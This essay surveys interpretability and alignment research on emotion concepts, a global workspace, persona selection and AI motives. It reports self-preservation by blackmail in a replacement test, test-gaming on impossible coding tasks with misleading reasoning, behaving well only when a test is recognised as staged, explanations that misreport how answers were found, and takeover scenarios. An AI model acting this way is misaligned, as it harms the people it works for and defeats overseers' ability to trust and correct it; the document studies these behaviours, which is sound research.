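The patterns responded to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. In one test, a user writes that some Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" pattern clearly stronger in the model's later layers. The arrangement of the patterns also resembled human ratings of emotions. Their main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the next at 0.66 with how intense it is. These results are good evidence that the model represents the concepts. The arrangement isn't very surprising, since Sofroniew and colleagues expect much simpler models of word meaning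 to show a similar one.

The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity or subtracting them, a method they call steering. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means that an activity the model had chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time.

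Another experiment tested whether the model would resort to blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of the model because the final version shows so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmails anyone in this scenario. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required summing a list of numbers impossibly fast, but a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers would pass the tests.

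| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

In each case, the change was only 5% of the typical size of the model's activity. The paper reports the 22% rate for a single scenario, while Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports it as the rate across several.

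Subtracting the desperation pattern stopped the blackmail, which suggests that the pattern contributes to it even without steering. The effects depended on the emotion, so they probably don't come merely from disturbing the network. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it no secret to use for blackmail. On the list task, a model steered towards desperation cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm, so a person reading only the text would have missed the cause.

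It is much less clear that the patterns work as emotions do in people. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model's patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same patterns represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on conversations, including some where speakers hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar conversations, but in ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with little emotional content. The model may instead retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant, which its attention mechanism makes easy. Human emotions also involve hormones and heart rate. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional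 computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

The patterns seem to come largely from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues measured them in the model before and after post-training, and the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training strengthened patterns such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened "playful" and "enthusiastic". The researchers used the same set of patterns for both versions, which assumes that each pattern means the same thing in both. This is plausible, but extracting a separate set from the earlier version would have tested it.

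*Do LLMs “Feel”?* also studies the mechanisms behind emotional language. It guides a model to express different emotions in response to texts that contain no emotion words. Any difference in the model's activity should then come from its own processing of emotion rather than from emotion words in the input.

### A workspace for concepts the model can report

According to global workspace theory, the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate reasoning by putting it in a small shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. Most of the brain's activity, such as keeping us upright, never enters this workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Claude.

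They started from the fact that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. For each layer of the network, they worked out how a small change in activity there affects the activity of the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts and all later positions in each text:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity in this layer)

Combining J with the weights that turn the model's final activity into words gives one pattern for each word in its vocabulary. When a word's pattern is active, the model is more likely to produce that word at some point, though it may never do so.

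Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments that swapped these patterns. In one, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" pattern appeared partway through the network, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model therefore uses the same pattern for the country in all four kinds of question.

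These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers deleted the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Similarly, when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but still continued the passage in Spanish.

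There is strong evidence that the model uses these representations to reason. Anthropic goes further and suggests that a workspace is "a general solution" to certain problems that intelligent systems arrive at on their own. This suggestion has some support because nobody designed the structure. The researchers also searched only for patterns that the model could put into words, then found that the same patterns support reasoning and respond to instructions, which the search did not guarantee.

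But the model learned from text by people who have a workspace and write down what is in it. It may have developed a similar structure partly by learning to predict their reasoning, which is the inheritance reading of training. As with the forebrains of birds and mammals, a possible shared source makes the similarity weaker evidence that the problem requires this mechanism. Finding a workspace in a network trained only on protein sequences or board games would be much stronger evidence.

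The match is also coarse. The brain sustains its workspace by looping signals through the same circuits, whereas the model's workspace develops during a single pass through its layers. Human working memory fades within seconds, but the model can recall anything it stored from earlier in the text. Its workspace consists almost entirely of words, while ours also holds images and sounds. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether anything in the model corresponds to the sudden "ignition" with which information is thought to enter the brain's workspace. Even so, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, describe "several points of close similarity" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings in another model.

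In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace of the released version of Sonnet 4.5 while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on representing the scenario as staged, so an observer who inferred from that behaviour that the model disliked blackmail would have been too confident.

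### Adding one way and describing another

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines the answer, because only one of them ends in 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

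The model clearly represents the schoolbook method, since it can explain the method correctly. It used that representation to write the explanation, but apparently not to find the answer. The mimicry reading of training predicts this, because people who explain a sum usually describe carrying, and a model learns to write the same thing.

The workspace study seems to show the opposite. A model had to work out 3² − 2 "in its head" while copying out an unrelated sentence, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its workspace, which are the correct steps in order. Both results can be correct, because adding two small numbers may be so well practised that it bypasses the workspace, as continuing a Spanish passage does. The model would then have no steps to report. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and methods. If it's right, a model's account of its reasoning will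 be more reliable for unfamiliar multi-step problems than for things it does automatically. The same could be true of its accounts of its motives.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why assistants seem so human. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate the characters who appear in text, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, knowing what sort of character an assistant is playing should help predict its behaviour. Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers.

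One version treats each training example as evidence about the character:

P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 1% to it being malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security hole into someone's code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one such example, the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to about 83%. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay near 1%.

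These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to claim that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

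Evidence from inside models also supports the claim that they use their representations of human characters to act. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern that strongly controls this broader misbehaviour and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found that an axis separating the Assistant from other characters was already present before post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may be lopsided, because researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns that a model reuses from pretraining than ones it learns later.

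Some behaviour fits less well with the view that a language model simulates a human-like character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that the sum was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests, although no ordinary character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the network doing the simulating. They compare it to a novelist whose character gives the wrong boiling point for water because the novelist doesn't know the right one.

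That is reasonable for gaps in knowledge, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be counted as a failed simulation. The insecure-code experiments are better evidence because both versions trained on essentially the same code and differed mainly in what writing it implied about the character.

### Whether anything besides the character has aims

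The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant's aims are the only ones in the system. On one extreme view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. People who hold this second view often draw the creature as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

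Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between, where a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive the user even though no character in it was dishonest, and a researcher who looked for a representation of lying might find nothing.

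The existing evidence doesn't settle whether the network has preferences of its own, separate from the Assistant's. Without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a computer file, and showed no sign of an agenda of its own. But in another experiment, the Assistant's preferences appeared in text written as the user. In the prompt, a user announces a coin flip. Heads means a question about dice, which is among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The prompt stops mid-sentence, just before the user gives the result. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The tendency appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, whereas the same model before post-training was typically close to even. Perhaps the network itself has acquired the preferences,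 or perhaps the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes.

Heavier reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, could weaken the account. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse their characters anyway, because training tends to adapt what already exists. They compare this to evolution, which built the forelimbs of many vertebrates from the same bones.

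The comparison supports them only partly. A bat's wing and a dolphin's flipper share bones, but someone who knew only the flipper would not have predicted flight. Likewise, a model could keep its machinery for simulating people and use it in ways that no person would, especially if it is rewarded for tasks that people don't do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings.

Nobody knows how much post-training adds. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that models struggle to learn ciphers rare in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch. Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account became less accurate. They didn't measure this, and they think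 the account could become much less useful in future.

### Having a concept without the drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems much more capable than people will probably pursue aims that people would find worthless. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* as follows. Training rewards behaviour, and a complicated mix of strange drives can produce the rewarded behaviour. A superintelligent system with such drives would be able to take over the world and reshape it to satisfy them, and the result would have almost no value for us.

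One objection to the first step is that language models are trained on human text. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, on the book's website, acknowledges that this training makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but argues that it doesn't help much. A model needs a concept of kindness to predict what kind people write, whether or not kindness motivates it. Its drives depend on the balance among many internal forces, which could shift when the system becomes smarter or faces new circumstances. To show how strange the result can be, the website gives the example of chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

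The website also compares the problem to monkeys at typewriters. If the monkeys had to type only the first act of *Hamlet*, and their typing errors were corrected, success would be vastly more likely but still hopelessly improbable. Similarly, if the chance of getting an AI's drives exactly right were one in a trillion, a thousandfold improvement would raise it only to one in a billion. This argument works if the target really is that small, which many of the critics dispute.

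The best support for Yudkowsky and Soares may be how hard it is to infer a rule from behaviour, as with the animals whose different breeding rules gave the same result until a warm winter. An AI that helps people because it values their welfare could behave just like one that helps because it values approval, as long as welfare and approval go together in training.

The emotion study provides evidence on both sides. It shows that human concepts affect what a model does, but Yudkowsky and Soares already accept on the website that such concepts may get tangled up in whatever drives an AI. Human-like influences can also be harmful, as desperation was in the blackmail test. Even "loving" had a worrying effect. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely pointed out that people remember the matches and forget the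 misses. With the "loving" pattern added, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. Some loving people might do the same, but many would have worried about the user, so the model may use the concept differently from most people.

### Carlsmith's case

Carlsmith gives two replies. The first is that the evidence for alien motives is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They often compare AI training to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. But humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have made fitness a motive. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, before developers train it to act as an assistant. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts become motives.

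Carlsmith adds that fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave well in many situations their training didn't include. If strange AI behaviour is evidence that motives are alien, its absence is evidence that they aren't. By the time of the essay, in 2025, models that misbehaved had mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal.

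Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the models' motives are strange. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith showed an OpenAI model's written reasoning about whether to cheat. The reasoning was repeatedly interrupted by phrases such as "they parted illusions". Such phrases hardly suggest a human mind, though they don't necessarily reflect strange motives.

The other reply is that safety may not require human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for an AI that reshapes the world to fit its own values, because small errors in those values could then have enormous effects. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. This goal might tolerate more error, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would. An AI whose idea of honesty differs a little from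 ours could likewise be safe if the differences don't matter in the situations it actually meets.

A motive's effect on behaviour depends a lot on its form. One AI might try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and could tell a lie now to prevent five later. Another might reject any action that involves lying, even if it will tell five lies later as a result. Carlsmith hopes for the second kind of motive, applied to acts such as resisting shutdown. An AI with that motive would try to take over only if its interest in power outweighed its aversion to the necessary acts, the risk of failure and its satisfaction with the safe alternatives.

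This criticism of the argument seems right, since strange motives don't imply that an AI will seize power. It is less reassuring about any particular system. As Carlsmith acknowledges, alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. An AI that was deliberately hiding its aims would also undermine tests of whether its good behaviour carries over to new situations.

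### Shared concepts under strong optimization

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a blog post from May 2026, explains how a model could share our concepts and still be dangerous. It proposes that learners converge on the same concepts when they face similar pressures and data, much as sharks and dolphins converged on a similar body shape. One widespread pressure is to save resources. Describing every atom in an apple would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but a few numbers, such as the apple's position and momentum, are often enough to predict what the apple will do.

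The post contrasts this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which some concepts reflect the structure of the world so well that very different minds would discover them. Temperature is the standard example. If "good" is a natural concept, a capable model that learns from human data should learn a concept close to ours. If it is only convergent, the model's concept and ours may agree in many cases but still differ when the architecture, the training or the strength of optimization changes.

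Suppose a model's idea of a good outcome matches ours for 99.9% of options, but it rates the other 0.1% above everything else. A model that picks an option at random will almost never pick a bad one. A model that compares N options and takes the highest-rated will pick a bad one whenever the set contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ:

| Options compared | Chance of choosing a bad one |
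|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The argument depends on the model overrating the options it gets wrong. If it rated them no higher than the rest, the chance of picking a wrong one would stay at 0.1% however many options it compared. Images that fool classifiers show that this overrating happens in vision. The post gives the example of the multi-resolution classifier, whose errors looked more human, but stronger attacks still defeated it. This is better evidence for the warning about optimization than for the idea that this design gives a network human visual concepts.

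An audience member at Carlsmith's talk raised a similar worry, that future systems might search through far more options than current ones. Carlsmith replied that an AI which merely rejects dishonest actions isn't searching for the most honest one, so it has less reason to reach the extreme cases. But an AI with a strong goal can end up searching for plans that its rule fails to reject. If the rule misses one harmful plan in 1,000, an AI that works through 10,000 will probably find one that gets past it. Carlsmith accepts this problem and thinks the rule also has to block enough of the neighbouring plans, which may or may not be hard.

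One reader of the post doubted that convergent and natural concepts differ as clearly as the post suggests, because the main pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to almost any learner. The same reader guessed that not every kind of agent would discover the human idea of "good", but thought it might be natural for a system that has to predict humans. Language models have to do this, so they may well acquire the concept even if intelligent aliens would not.

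Another reader argued that human morality is an adaptation to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures would share it, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. Another reply was that moral instincts differ from moral concepts, since people understand both complete selfishness and complete selflessness without being either. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point, and it exposes a gap in the hypothesis, because even a complete match between a model's concept of good and ours would not show that the model acts on it.

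One reader asked how to find out whether a model's idea of good differs from ours before relying on it. Carlsmith mentions that ChatGPT draws an ordinary cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible. That is mildly encouraging, but such a request is a weak test of the concept. A harder test would be to search for the texts that most strongly activate a model's representation of honesty and ask people whether those texts are honest. If people saw only gibberish or flattery, the shared concept would be fragile in the way the hypothesis predicts. Even if they judged the texts honest, a stronger search might still find some that they didn't.
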